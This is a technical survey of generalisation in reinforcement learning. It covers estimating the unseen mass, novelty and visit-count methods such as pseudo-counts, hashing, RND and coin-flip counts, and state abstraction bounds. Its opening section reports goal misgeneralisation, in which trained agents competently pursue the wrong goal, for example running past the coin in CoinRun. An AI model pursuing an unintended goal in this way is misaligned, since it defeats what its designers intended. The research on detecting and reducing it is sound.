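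More recent work examines which levels an agent should train on, as well as how many. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses automatically generated grid worlds to compare domain randomisation, which draws levels at random, with regret-based methods, which look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The choice of method matters most for agents that have learned to pursue the wrong goal.

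### Capable agents with the wrong goal

In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), described in *Institutional AI* (2026), agents learned to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys later outnumbered chests, the agents collected every key, although only half were useful.

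Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it as an agent remaining capable in new situations but pursuing the wrong goal. The cause is an ambiguity in the training environment. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward on every level where the coin is at the end, so the reward does not favor the right goal. Training on ten thousand more levels of the same kind would make the agent better at avoiding obstacles but would not resolve the ambiguity.

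A few levels that separate the two goals may not be enough either. Suppose the coin is somewhere else on 1% of training levels, and an agent that always runs to the end earns 0 on those and 1 on the rest. Its average is 0.99, so training on random levels may stop before correcting its behaviour on the last 1%. A method that searches for the largest shortfall would concentrate on those levels, where the agent misses the full reward of 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves more generally that a policy can nearly maximise the average reward and still pursue the wrong goal, but not if it nearly minimises the largest expected shortfall. In its experiments, agents trained by domain randomisation pursued wrong goals. Current regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest expected shortfall. They also need a generator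 that can produce levels on which the two goals differ.

Predicting which goal an agent will pursue is harder. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to seek one object, or two different objects in successive stages, then places them in environments with two objects and counts how often they choose each. It aims to predict these choices from the agent's training history, because earlier work showed what can go wrong but not how the behaviour arises.

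For an agent that acts exactly like the expert in every seen state, the expected loss is the probability that an episode reaches an unseen state, multiplied by the average reward lost in such episodes. The Good–Turing estimate for episodes covers only the probability. Suppose two agents each reach an unseen state in 2% of episodes. If one loses an average of 0.5 in those episodes and the other loses 80, their expected losses are 0.01 and 1.6. The average loss can even be negative, if the agent happens to do better than the expert. All the limits above assume that the worst possible outcome is to earn nothing. If a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause damage, the range of rewards must include that damage, and the limit on the loss grows accordingly. Counting states does not reveal the average loss, so engineers have to measure it by testing the agent in states that were absent from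 its training.

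## Counting visits when almost every observation is new

A robot that acts on camera images may never receive the same image twice. Even a small 84 × 84 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10^16,992 possible values, and a little sensor noise can change it. If the warehouse robot records 10,000 images and no two are identical, every image is a singleton, and the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 10,000/10,000, or 1.

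The estimate is correct but useless. As Berend and Kontorovich point out, the unseen mass of a continuous distribution is 1 at every sample size. It is 1 whether a robot is in an aisle it has filmed for a year or a hall it has never entered. To tell these cases apart, engineers need a rule for when two observations are similar enough to count as the same.

### Distance to the nearest recorded observation

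*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) studies the probability that a new observation lies farther than a chosen distance r from every observation in the sample. If r is smaller than the gap between any two distinct states, this probability is the ordinary unseen mass.

The leave-one-out argument still works. We remove each observation in turn and check whether any other lies within r of it. The estimate is the share of observations with no such neighbour. Suppose ten independent records put the robot at 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 3.5, 3.6 and 5.0 metres along the aisle.

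| Distance r | Positions with no neighbour within r | Estimated unseen mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | All ten | 1.0 |
| 0.15 m | 0.2, 1.1, 2.2, 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 m | 1.1, 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 m | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 m | None | 0 |

The right r depends on how far the robot can be from a familiar position and still act correctly, and the ten readings don't determine that distance.

For any fixed r, the estimate has an error bound that does not depend on the distribution or the number of dimensions. Maurer proves that the typical error is at most √(7/n), which is 0.026 for 10,000 independent observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 1/n + √(3/(nδ)). For the same 10,000 observations, this bound is 0.078 at 95% confidence and 0.55 at 99.9%. It is unclear whether a bound exists that grows more slowly with the required confidence.

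For an upper limit alone, Maurer has a better method. Go through the record in order, and let T be the share of the last m observations that were farther than r from everything before them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen mass is at most

T + √(2 ln(1/δ)/m).

With m = 5,000, the margin is 0.035 at 95% confidence and only 0.053 at 99.9%. In a second version, which is much tighter when T is small, the unseen mass is at most 2T + 2.9 × ln(1/δ)/m. If none of the last 5,000 observations was new on arrival, so T = 0, the 95% limit is 0.0017. The rule of three would give 0.0006, but it needs 5,000 hold-out observations, while Maurer's limit uses the training record. Maurer's limit can be loose because T tends to be too high, since each observation is compared with only part of the record.

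These results require independent draws. Consecutive camera frames in a trajectory are nearly identical, so the estimate can be far too low, as with the sticky process.

### What dimension does to the answer

Take a robot arm whose joints turn freely, and suppose that it takes up 10,000 independent poses with every joint angle equally likely. Two poses are similar if each joint differs by at most r. With r = 18°, a single joint matches with probability 36/360, or 0.1, so D joints all match with probability 0.1^D. The expected unseen mass is therefore (1 − 0.1^D)^10,000. The same calculation for other values of r gives:

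| Joints | r = 18° | r = 36° | r = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | Below 0.000001 | Practically 0 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.53 | Practically 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.00006 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With ten joints, the unseen mass becomes small only if the engineers treat two poses as similar even when every joint differs by up to a quarter turn, which is far too coarse for most tasks.

Berend and Kontorovich give a general limit. If N balls of radius r cover the whole space, the expected unseen mass is at most N/(en), the same formula as for N discrete states. For the arm with r = 18°, N is 10^D. The limit is 0.37 for four joints, which is close to the true value. For six joints it is 37, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

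The intrinsic dimension of a set of observations, meaning the number of independent ways they vary, can be far smaller than the number of measurements in each one. An image has thousands of pixels, but if it depends only on the robot's position on the floor and its heading, the intrinsic dimension is three. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) gives the radius within which every possible observation has at least one of n independent samples. Provided that no region is too improbable, this radius shrinks like (ln n/n)^(1/s), where s is the intrinsic dimension. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the radius requires 8 times as much data for s = 3 and about 1,000 times as much for s = 10.

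In high dimensions, the unseen mass itself can also vary widely between samples. In Maurer's example, observations lie on a sphere of radius 1 in a space with very many dimensions, except for a rare one at the centre. Random points on such a sphere are about 1.41 apart, so with r = 1.2 nearly all of them are isolated and the unseen mass is close to 1. But the centre is only 1 away from every point on the sphere, so a sample that includes it has an unseen mass of 0. The estimate is accurate in both cases, but one more observation can move it from about 1 to 0. This cannot happen in low dimensions, because one observation can be close to only a few that are isolated from each other (two on a line, five in a plane).

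The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of r. If a lamp brightens every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 5 levels, the new image is 5 × 84 = 420 from the original in Euclidean distance. A distant pallet that changes a 4 × 4 block of pixels by 100 levels produces a distance of only 400. Any r small enough to separate the pallet from a clear aisle therefore also makes the brighter aisle count as new.

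### Pseudo-counts from a learned density

Engineers can train a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible observation, instead of fixing a distance. Training on one image of the aisle also raises the probability of similar images. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) turn such a model into a visit counter in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Let ρ be the probability the model assigns to an observation, and ρ′ the probability it assigns after training on that observation once more.

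1. Assume that the model behaves as if it had counted N visits in a total of M observations, so ρ = N/M.
2. One more visit should raise both counts by one, so ρ′ = (N + 1)/(M + 1).
3. Solving these two equations for M gives M = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).
4. Multiplying by ρ gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the model stores only frequencies, the formula recovers the true count. For a state with 10 visits in 1,000 steps, ρ is 10/1,000 = 0.01 and ρ′ is 11/1,001 ≈ 0.010989. The numerator is 0.01 × 0.989011 and the denominator is 0.000989011, so the pseudo-count is exactly 10. A model that starts with one imaginary visit to each state, as in Laplace's rule, gives one more than the true count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works this out for a model with four labels.

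Pseudo-counts still work when single images have extremely small probabilities, because they then depend only on the ratio of ρ′ to ρ. If one more visit raises the probability by 10%, the pseudo-count is about 10, and if it doubles the probability, the pseudo-count is about 1.

The formula therefore measures how fast the model learns, which can differ from how often the agent has visited a state. Consider a model that moves each probability a fraction α of the way toward the latest observation, with α = n^(−2/3) after n steps. Bellemare and colleagues note that its probabilities converge to the true ones. But for a state with probability 0.01, the pseudo-count is (1 − α)/α × 0.01. After 1,000 steps the pseudo-count is 0.99, while the expected true count is 10. After a million steps they are 100 and 10,000. The ratio of pseudo-counts to true counts settles at a positive value only if the model's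 rate of learning falls like 1/n.

Bellemare and colleagues tested their method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The agent alternated between waiting and moving up, for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was nearly zero at first and then grew roughly in line with the number of visits. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly but were only a fraction of the true counts, and their ratio was also wrong.

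*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images. The theory requires the probability the model assigns to an observation to rise after each visit and the learning rate to fall over time. Such a network is not guaranteed to meet these requirements.

A pseudo-count does not give the unseen mass. Adding up the model's probability over all observations with a low pseudo-count would give an estimate, but it would depend on the model's accuracy where it has the least data. A low density is also not the same as a low probability of being seen, because density depends on the units. Switching a position reading from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses normalizing flows, a type of network that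 outputs true densities, but only to favour rarely visited behaviour, and the units do not matter for that purpose.

### Counting hash codes

*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler method. A hash function converts each observation into a short code, and the agent counts how often each code occurs. The paper's SimHash method multiplies the observation's features by a random matrix with k rows and keeps only the signs of the k results, so there are 2^k possible codes.

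The code length k, like the distance r, controls how similar two observations must be to count as the same. Two observations whose feature vectors form an angle of θ degrees share each sign with probability 1 − θ/180, so they share the whole code with probability about (1 − θ/180)^k. At an angle of 10°, this probability is 0.40 for 16 signs and 0.03 for 64. At 1°, it is 0.91 for 16 signs and 0.70 for 64. Short codes merge places that differ, but increasing k soon makes every observation a singleton again. Similar observations can also land on opposite sides of a boundary, a weakness that *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies in methods that divide the space into a regular grid.

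Hash codes are discrete, so the Good–Turing estimator and its usual confidence intervals can be applied to the probability of meeting a new code, provided that the observations are independent and the hash function is fixed before the data arrive. Tang and colleagues also produce codes with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images. The intervals no longer apply in that case because the network keeps training on the agent's observations, which changes the hash function.

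The probability applies to codes, and a new situation can have the same code as one already seen. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, counting hash codes of raw pixels left the average score at 0. Applying the hash to a hand-designed simplification of the screen raised it to 238, while the pseudo-count agent scored 3,439. In Frostbite, another Atari game, learned codes gave 5,214 and pseudo-counts 1,450. These scores show how well each method guides exploration in a particular game, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate its counts are.

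### Errors in predicting a random network

Random network distillation, or RND, from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), uses a target network whose weights are random and never change. A second network trains on the agent's observations to predict the target's output. Its squared error tends to be low on observations similar to those in its training data and high on others, so the error can serve as a novelty score without any counting.

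Burda and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples rose.

Prediction error can come from causes other than a lack of data. The correct answer may be random, the predictor may be unable to represent it, or training may fail to find it. For example, an agent rewarded for failing to predict its next observation may keep watching television static because the static is random. RND avoids the first two causes because its target is a fixed function that the predictor could represent exactly, but training may still fail to find that function. The scale of the error also varies between environments and over time, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of its spread.

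Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, the expected value of the error equals the variance of a deep ensemble, up to a constant factor. This variance measures how much independently initialised networks disagree after training on the same data. In their experiments, the two quantities became closer as finite networks grew wider, but the theory does not yet cover finite networks.

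In the idealised case, the error is zero on every training observation, whether it occurred once or a thousand times. RND can then distinguish training observations from new ones, but it cannot count visits. With K outputs, the error on new observations varies by chance with a relative standard deviation of √(2/K), which is 6% for 512 outputs. This figure describes how precisely RND measures disagreement between networks. It does not measure how often the agent will meet observations on which they disagree.

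### Averages of random signs

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) obtains a count by training a network to predict random targets. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips d coins and records each result as +1 or −1. The network is trained to predict these signs from the state. Because a state gets new random signs on each visit, the best the network can do is output their average.

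The average of n random signs has an expected square of 1/n, so the mean square of the d outputs estimates 1/n. Suppose three visits to the aisle produce the signs (+, +, −, +), (+, −, −, −) and (−, +, −, +). The averages for the four coins are 1/3, 1/3, −1 and 1/3. Their squares add up to 12/9, and dividing by 4 gives 1/3, so the estimated count is 3.

The estimate in the example is exact only by luck. The estimate of 1/n has a relative standard deviation of √(2(1 − 1/n)/d), which for states visited many times is about 32% with 20 coins and 10% with 200. For a state visited once, the estimate has no error, because the square of a single sign is always 1. Lobel and colleagues prove that no other random target with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a lower variance.

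*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses normally distributed targets instead of coins. The method becomes RND as the noise in the targets shrinks to zero. The paper also proves an error bound for an ideal predictor with one output. For a state with 100 visits, the estimate of 1/n is within 0.020 of the true 0.010 with probability at least 90%, so the estimated count could be anywhere from about 34 to infinity. Averaging over many outputs reduces the error.

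A real network also outputs a value for states it has never seen. Lobel and colleagues found that without a correction, the output for a state very different from those seen tends to be close to 0, as if the agent had visited it countless times. They therefore add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that an unfamiliar state starts with a count of about 1. This works for exploration, but it gives an unseen state about the same count as a singleton.

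With camera images, an ideal predictor would treat every distinct image separately and give each a count of 1, which brings back the original problem. The counts are useful only because a real network gives similar images similar outputs. How similar the images must be depends on the network's architecture and training and, unlike r or k, isn't set explicitly.

### Tests against true counts

Lobel and colleagues tested the methods on a 42 × 42 grid in which the agent sees only images. After 100,000 steps, they compared each method's output for each cell with 1/√N, where N is the true number of visits to that cell. The coin-flip network predicted this value accurately. PixelCNN pseudo-counts had the wrong scale and gave the same value to cells with 1 visit and cells with 25. RND followed the trend better than PixelCNN but was much noisier than the coin-flip network, and its error fell faster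 than 1/√N for frequently visited cells.

Accurate counts helped most when the environment was random. In the deterministic version of the grid, agents did about equally well with coin flips and RND, but the coin-flip agent did better as the researchers replaced more actions with random ones. The same happened in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent needs several visits to learn the odds of a random outcome, so it is useful for the novelty score to distinguish 1 visit from 25.

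More recent work applies these methods to language models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning. *Count Counts* (2025) and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) use coin-flip counts to guide the search for new lines of reasoning. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compares three novelty scores on a small model and reports the average result on five mathematics tests:

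| Novelty score | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6 |
| None, with four times as many training steps | 47.3 |
| Average distance to the 16 nearest recent correct answers | 47.4 |
| Elliptical score | 48.1 |
| RND | 48.9 |

The elliptical score is high when an answer's features point in a direction that was rare among earlier answers. If every state had its own feature, the score would equal 1/√(1 + N). RND performed better in exploration even though its counts in the grid were poor, so good exploration does not imply accurate counts.

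An accurate count can also lead an agent to avoid useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* constructs a task in which an agent can choose to begin with an inspection. If it does, almost all its later observations are identical. When the task lasts 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a pseudo-count reward skips the inspection.

*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem with novelty scores: the most novel state may be impossible to reach. Its agent multiplies 1/count by an estimate of how easily it can reach each state, and heads for the state with the highest product. A state with 1 visit and a reachability of 0 scores 0, while one with 10 visits and a reachability of 0.8 scores 0.08. A state's count is the number of stored observations within a fixed radius of it, including itself. The agent updates these counts whenever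 it stores a new observation, so looking one up takes almost no computation.

This count can also be used to estimate the unseen mass, though Yang and colleagues do not mention this. An observation has a count of 1 exactly when no other stored observation lies within the radius, so Maurer's estimate is the share of stored observations with a count of 1. Maurer's error bounds do not apply here, because the observations come from trajectories under a changing policy.

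### From a novelty score to a probability

The table below shows what each method would ideally output for a state visited 0, 1 or 100 times, and whether the method gives the probability of meeting something new.

| Method | 0 visits | 1 visit | 100 visits | Probability of novelty with an error bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored observations within r | 0 or more | 1 or more | 100 or more | Yes, for independent draws and a fixed r |
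| Pseudo-count, frequency model | 0 | 1 | 100 | No |
| Hash-code count | 0 or more | 1 or more | 100 or more | Yes, for independent draws and a fixed hash |
| RND error | Above 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Mean square of coin-flip averages | About 1, with the correction | 1 | About 0.01 | No, only an error formula for the count |

Even a ranking by novelty can mislead if the scale of the scores changes. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against rescaling novelty scores separately for each batch of episodes. Suppose three episodes score 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 early in training, and three later ones score 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. Rescaling each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 turns both sets of scores into −1.2, 0 and 1.2, although the later episodes contain almost nothing new.

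Engineers can still obtain a probability from any of these scores with a hold-out sample. They freeze the network and its scaling, choose a threshold, and then record new, independent observations. If none of 3,000 observations scores above the threshold, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.001 on the probability that an observation will.

This limit is valid however poor the score is, but it bounds only how often scores exceed the threshold. Suppose 5% of the robot's images show a new hall, and a coin-flip network without the correction gives them all values near 0. A test of 3,000 images would include about 150 from the new hall. None of those would exceed the threshold, so the engineers would still get a limit of 0.001.

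## Merging states to reduce the unseen mass

Distances and hash codes group observations that look alike. An agent can also group situations that call for the same behaviour, even if they look different or lie at opposite ends of the warehouse. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state or history to an abstract state, and the agent treats all members of an abstract state as the same.

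Merging states never increases the unseen mass under either the training or the test distribution, because an abstract state is unseen only if all its members are unseen. In the earlier sample of twenty draws, E, F and G occurred once each and the Good–Turing estimate was 0.15. If E and F share an abstract state, that state occurs twice, G is the only singleton left and the estimate falls to 0.05. The engineers must choose the abstraction before they see the counts. Otherwise they could merge every singleton with A and get an estimate of 0 from any sample.

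Merging all states into one also reduces the unseen mass to 0, but the robot must then choose its actions in the same way everywhere. A useful abstraction has to reduce the unseen mass without losing too much reward.

### Which states an agent can merge

Bisimulation is a strict rule for merging states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it as letting states share an abstract state only if every action earns the same reward in each of them and leads to each abstract state with the same probability. Suppose the warehouse has two aisles, and driving toward the shelf succeeds 95% of the time in both. The robot can merge them without losing any reward. If the success rate in one aisle is 94%, bisimulation forbids the merger, even if the robot rarely goes there.

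Mustakim and Lehnert relax this with the successor-weighted model reduction, which tolerates differences in states that the agent seldom visits. Let r and P be the true rewards and transition probabilities, and let r̄ and P̄ be those of the abstract model. Two errors measure how far the model is from the truth:

reward error = Σ d(s, a) × |r(s, a) − r̄(φ(s), a)|

transition error = Σ d(s, a) × Σ |P(x | s, a) − P̄(x | φ(s), a)|

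The outer sums run over all state–action pairs, and the inner sum runs over all abstract states x. The weight d(s, a) is the discounted probability that a chosen policy visits state s and takes action a there. An abstraction qualifies if both errors stay below chosen limits.

Their example is an infinite chain of positions with a goal at the left end. The agent starts N steps from the goal, sees an arrow pointing left, and then sees nothing more until it arrives. Two abstract states, "at the goal" and "elsewhere", are enough. Moving left is guaranteed to reach the goal from the position next to it and never does from any position farther away. The abstract model merges all these positions into "elsewhere", so it has to give every one of them the same small chance of reaching the goal.

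For N = 10 and γ = 0.9, a policy that always moves left has a discounted weight of 0.039 on the last position before the goal and 0.613 on the other nine combined. If the abstract model uses the weighted average, moving left from "elsewhere" reaches the goal with probability 0.06. This is far from the true probability at the last position, but the weighted transition error is only 0.15. If the error were instead defined as the largest error at any position, it would be at least 1 whatever probability the model used. With N = 100, the weighted error falls to about 0.00001.

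Part of this improvement comes from discounting. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the best possible return is 0.39 for N = 10 and 0.00003 for N = 100. The mismatch near the goal gets so little weight because a reward that far away adds almost nothing to the return.

The abstraction's error also depends on the policy. A policy that always moves right never gets near the goal, so under its weights the whole chain can collapse into one abstract state. Mustakim and Lehnert's guarantee therefore requires small errors under both the best policy in the real task and the best policy in the abstract model, but engineers know neither policy when they choose the abstraction.

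### The bound on test performance

Mustakim and Lehnert's Theorem 1 applies to an agent that learns the best policy for the abstract version of its training task and then uses it in testing. The environment stays the same, but the starting states can be entirely different. With V again the largest possible discounted total, the theorem states that

value loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [reward error + (γV/2) × transition error + reward shift + (γV/2) × transition shift].

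The sum has one term for the best test policy and one for the learned policy, each weighted by the states that the policy visits in testing. The reward and transition errors measure the loss from merging states that differ. The two shifts measure how much the abstract task changes between training and testing. The factor V/2 appears because an error of x in the transition probabilities moves at most x/2 of the probability from the best next state to the worst.

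The abstract task can change between training and testing even in a fixed environment, because its probabilities are averages over the merged histories and the mix of histories can change. More training does not reduce this shift. In the grid search with "warm" and "cold" signals, an agent that starts three steps from the goal is one step away after two warm signals, while an agent that starts 50 steps away still has 48 to go. An agent that remembers only the last two signals cannot tell these situations apart, although the next step can end the search only in the first.

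The bound is sensitive to small errors, especially when γ is close to 1. If the only non-zero term is a transition error of 0.01 under both policies, the bound on the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9, but 99 out of a possible 100 for γ = 0.99.

### Four ways to choose a wrong action

Mustakim and Lehnert distinguish four types of error. The examples here use the warehouse robot.

| Error | Cause | Example |
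|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The abstraction merges situations that need different actions | The aisle and the charger share an abstract state, so the robot cannot drive to the shelf from one and to the dock from the other |
| Type 2 | Training is too short to learn about every abstract state | The robot has tried a new route once and estimates its success rate at 0% or 100% |
| Type 3 | Testing leads to abstract states that training rarely or never visited | The second hall is a separate abstract state, and its door was locked in training |
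| Type 4 | An abstract state behaves differently in testing | The aisle and the side corridor share an abstract state. The robot learned in the aisle but now starts in the corridor, where the same action fails |

Only Type 3 errors come from the test unseen mass. Merging the second hall with the first removes them, but if the shelves are in different places in the two halls, it creates Type 1 or Type 4 errors instead.

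Merging states can mislead an agent even when the states have the same best action. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives an example with two states and two actions. Action α earns 1/6 in the first state and 1 in the second, while β earns 0 and 1/2. Taking α always leads to the first state, and taking β leads to either state with equal probability. For an agent that cares only about the next reward, α is better in both states. But if the agent merges them, it finds that always taking α earns 1/6 per step on average and always taking β earns 1/4, so it chooses β. The same reversal happens for every discount factor below 0.4.

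### How many abstract states to use

Mustakim and Lehnert's Corollary 1 turns the theorem into a statement about the number of abstract states, n. It assumes that the agent learns the abstract model to within ε in the abstract states it has seen and makes arbitrary predictions in the others. With |A| actions, the loss is at most of order

1/n^|A| + (1 − u)ε + u + B.

Here B is a limit on Type 4 errors, and u is the expected unseen mass at test time, which equals (n − 1)/(T + n − 1) after T training steps under the flat prior and independent draws discussed earlier. With 900 training steps, increasing the number of abstract states n from 10 to 100 raises u from 0.01 to 0.10. The first term falls as n grows, because a finer abstraction merges fewer states that differ. The two effects together give a U-shaped curve in n, so both too few and too many abstract states do worse than a number in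 between.

The proof does not support the corollary's first term as printed. It relies on Lemma 13, which groups states by reward. Dividing the reward range into intervals of width w gives about 1/w intervals per action and (1/w)^|A| combinations. With n abstract states, the reward error is therefore of order n^(−1/|A|), not the printed n^(−|A|). For four actions and 16 abstract states, the lemma gives 0.5, while the corollary's formula gives 0.000015.

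This changes where the curve is lowest. With four actions, 10,000 training steps, all constants set to 1 and no other errors, the printed formula is lowest at 8 abstract states, while the version with the lemma's exponent is lowest at about 570. These numbers are only illustrations, since neither result specifies its constants, but an engineer who relied on the printed formula would merge far too many states.

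For transitions, the lemma's bound rises once there are more than three abstract states. The proof groups states by matching their probabilities of reaching each of the n abstract states under each action. That is n|A| numbers, so each additional abstract state adds more to match. The resulting bound is n^(−1/(n|A|)), which approaches 1 as n grows. With four actions, it is 0.91 for three abstract states, 0.94 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The proof therefore shows that the bound falls as n grows for rewards but not for transitions, and the theorem needs both.

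The transition error need not fall steadily as abstract states are added, either. In the ten-step chain, it is 0 with one abstract state, because every action leads back to that state. It rises to 0.15 with two and is 0 again when every position has its own.

A different way of merging does give a falling branch. Hutter groups histories by their optimal action values, meaning the expected discounted reward of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a loss of at most ε′ requires no more than

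(3/(ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|

abstract states, however large the environment is. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as n^(−1/|A|), and the merged states need not have matching transitions. In one of Hutter's examples, two merged states lead back to their own abstract state with probabilities of 0.5 and 0. The merger is harmless because differences in reward make up for this and both states have the same value.

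The number of abstract states can still be enormous. For γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 1 out of 10, the limit is 9 million states with two actions and 81 trillion with four. Hutter also points out that an agent with the optimal action values would already know what to do. The theorem is useful mainly as a reason to search for abstractions that preserve these values without requiring the transitions to match. It does not cover a shift between training and testing.

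### The warm–cold experiment

Mustakim and Lehnert found the U shape in an experiment with the warm–cold grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right and receives a signal indicating only whether it has come closer to the goal. Its abstract state consists of its last k actions and signals. Four actions and two signals give up to 8^k abstract states, or 4,096 for k = 4 and about 17 million for k = 8.

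The researchers built the agent's policy by enumeration instead of trial and error. For each k, they listed the histories that can occur within a fixed number of steps when the agent starts at most three steps from the goal. They counted how often each action was optimal after each history and stored the counts in a dictionary. In testing, the agent looked up its recent history and chose each action with probability proportional to its count, or chose at random if the history was missing. This design rules out Type 2 errors because the dictionary contains everything that training could have taught the agent.

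They tested the agent at distances such as 10, 50 and 100 steps from the goal, with five walks from every starting position and a limit of 500 steps per walk. At 50 steps, four-step histories gave the fewest wrong actions. One or two steps of history contained too little information about the direction of the goal. With more than four steps, the agent made more mistakes, which the researchers traced to histories missing from the dictionary. When the dictionary contained its history, the agent rarely chose a wrong action.

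Long histories are missing from the dictionary because they reveal the distance from the goal as well as the direction. An agent that starts three steps away can receive at most three warm signals in a row unless it first moves away, while one that starts 50 steps away can receive 50. A long run of warm signals is therefore absent from the dictionary, although the right response is to keep going.

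When the agent also started within three steps of the goal during testing, longer histories reduced the number of wrong actions to about two. This is close to the best possible, since any agent needs about two moves to find out where the goal is. When the agent started farther away, the number of wrong actions grew at most in proportion to the distance.

The harm from long histories depends on what the agent does when it has no entry for the current history. Instead of acting at random, it could drop the oldest steps until it finds a match. An agent with eight-step histories would then do about as well as one with four-step histories whenever the longer history was new. The experiment therefore shows that treating every long history as unrelated to the others hurts performance, but not that storing long histories does.

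### The sign-chain experiment

In the second experiment, the agent starts on one side of a goal and sees a sign pointing it left or right, then sees nothing until it reaches the goal. It trains equally often from a nearby position on each side and is tested from positions farther out. The abstraction has three states: "the sign pointed left", "the sign pointed right" and "at the goal".

With this abstraction, the agent took the shortest path from every distance tested. Without it, an agent using a dictionary of complete histories soon did no better than random actions, because histories of five or ten steps had not occurred in training. The training and test positions have no state in common, yet merging reduces the test unseen mass to 0. Mustakim and Lehnert add that the abstraction would fail if the agent trained on only one side of the goal. The agent would never have learned what the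 other sign means, and the abstract state for that sign would be unseen.

The agent does much better here than Theorem 1 guarantees. Suppose the goal is 3 steps away in training and 30 in testing, γ is 0.9, rewards are at most 1 per step, and the abstract probabilities are averages over the visited positions. An agent that follows the sign then reaches the goal with an average probability of 0.30 per step in training and 0.005 in testing. The bound allows a loss of about 51 from this transition shift alone, although the return in this task is at most 1 and the agent's actual loss is zero. The bound is this loose because it depends on how well the abstract model predicts when the agent will arrive, which the agent doesn't need to know to choose the right direction.

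### Whether small abstract state spaces are necessary

Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that an agent may need to work with a small, finite set of abstract states to generalise to larger tasks, and they suggest that this could be a better approach than increasing model capacity. Part of their argument is sound. An agent that treats every history separately can learn about only finitely many of infinitely many histories, so to generalise, an agent must use its experience in some histories to guide its behaviour in others.

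Corollary 1 does not imply that the set of abstract states has to be small. It gives only an upper bound on the loss, and the loss may not rise when the bound does. The corollary also assumes arbitrary predictions in every unseen abstract state, but an agent that generalises from similar states can predict better than that. For example, the imitation theorem of Foster and colleagues bounds the loss even if every state is new.

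In both experiments, the researchers supplied the abstraction and left the design of algorithms that learn one to future work. This is a serious gap because performance on the training task may not show which abstraction will transfer. An agent can solve the warm–cold task from three steps away using either complete or short histories, and the difference appears only at greater distances.

Other researchers train agents to learn abstractions. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes neural networks that learn to place states close together when they behave alike. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, add a learnable mask to the agent's inputs and show that it tends to suppress distracting inputs. *BIFROST* (2026) learns a shared representation from paired data, so that a policy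 can move from a simulator to the real world even when the agent cannot observe its full state. The paired data give the agent information about the test environment that an agent with only a training log lacks. Learning to ignore irrelevant features has not solved the problem of generalisation either, since Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *DSAP*, still describe generalising to new goals in different environments as a central challenge.

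Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) provide the best evidence against the need for a small set of abstract states in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals at most 10 metres away and then gave it more distant ones. The robot observes 27 measurements, and the researchers did not restrict it to such a set. With several of the training methods, it still reached some of the distant goals, though no method was perfect.

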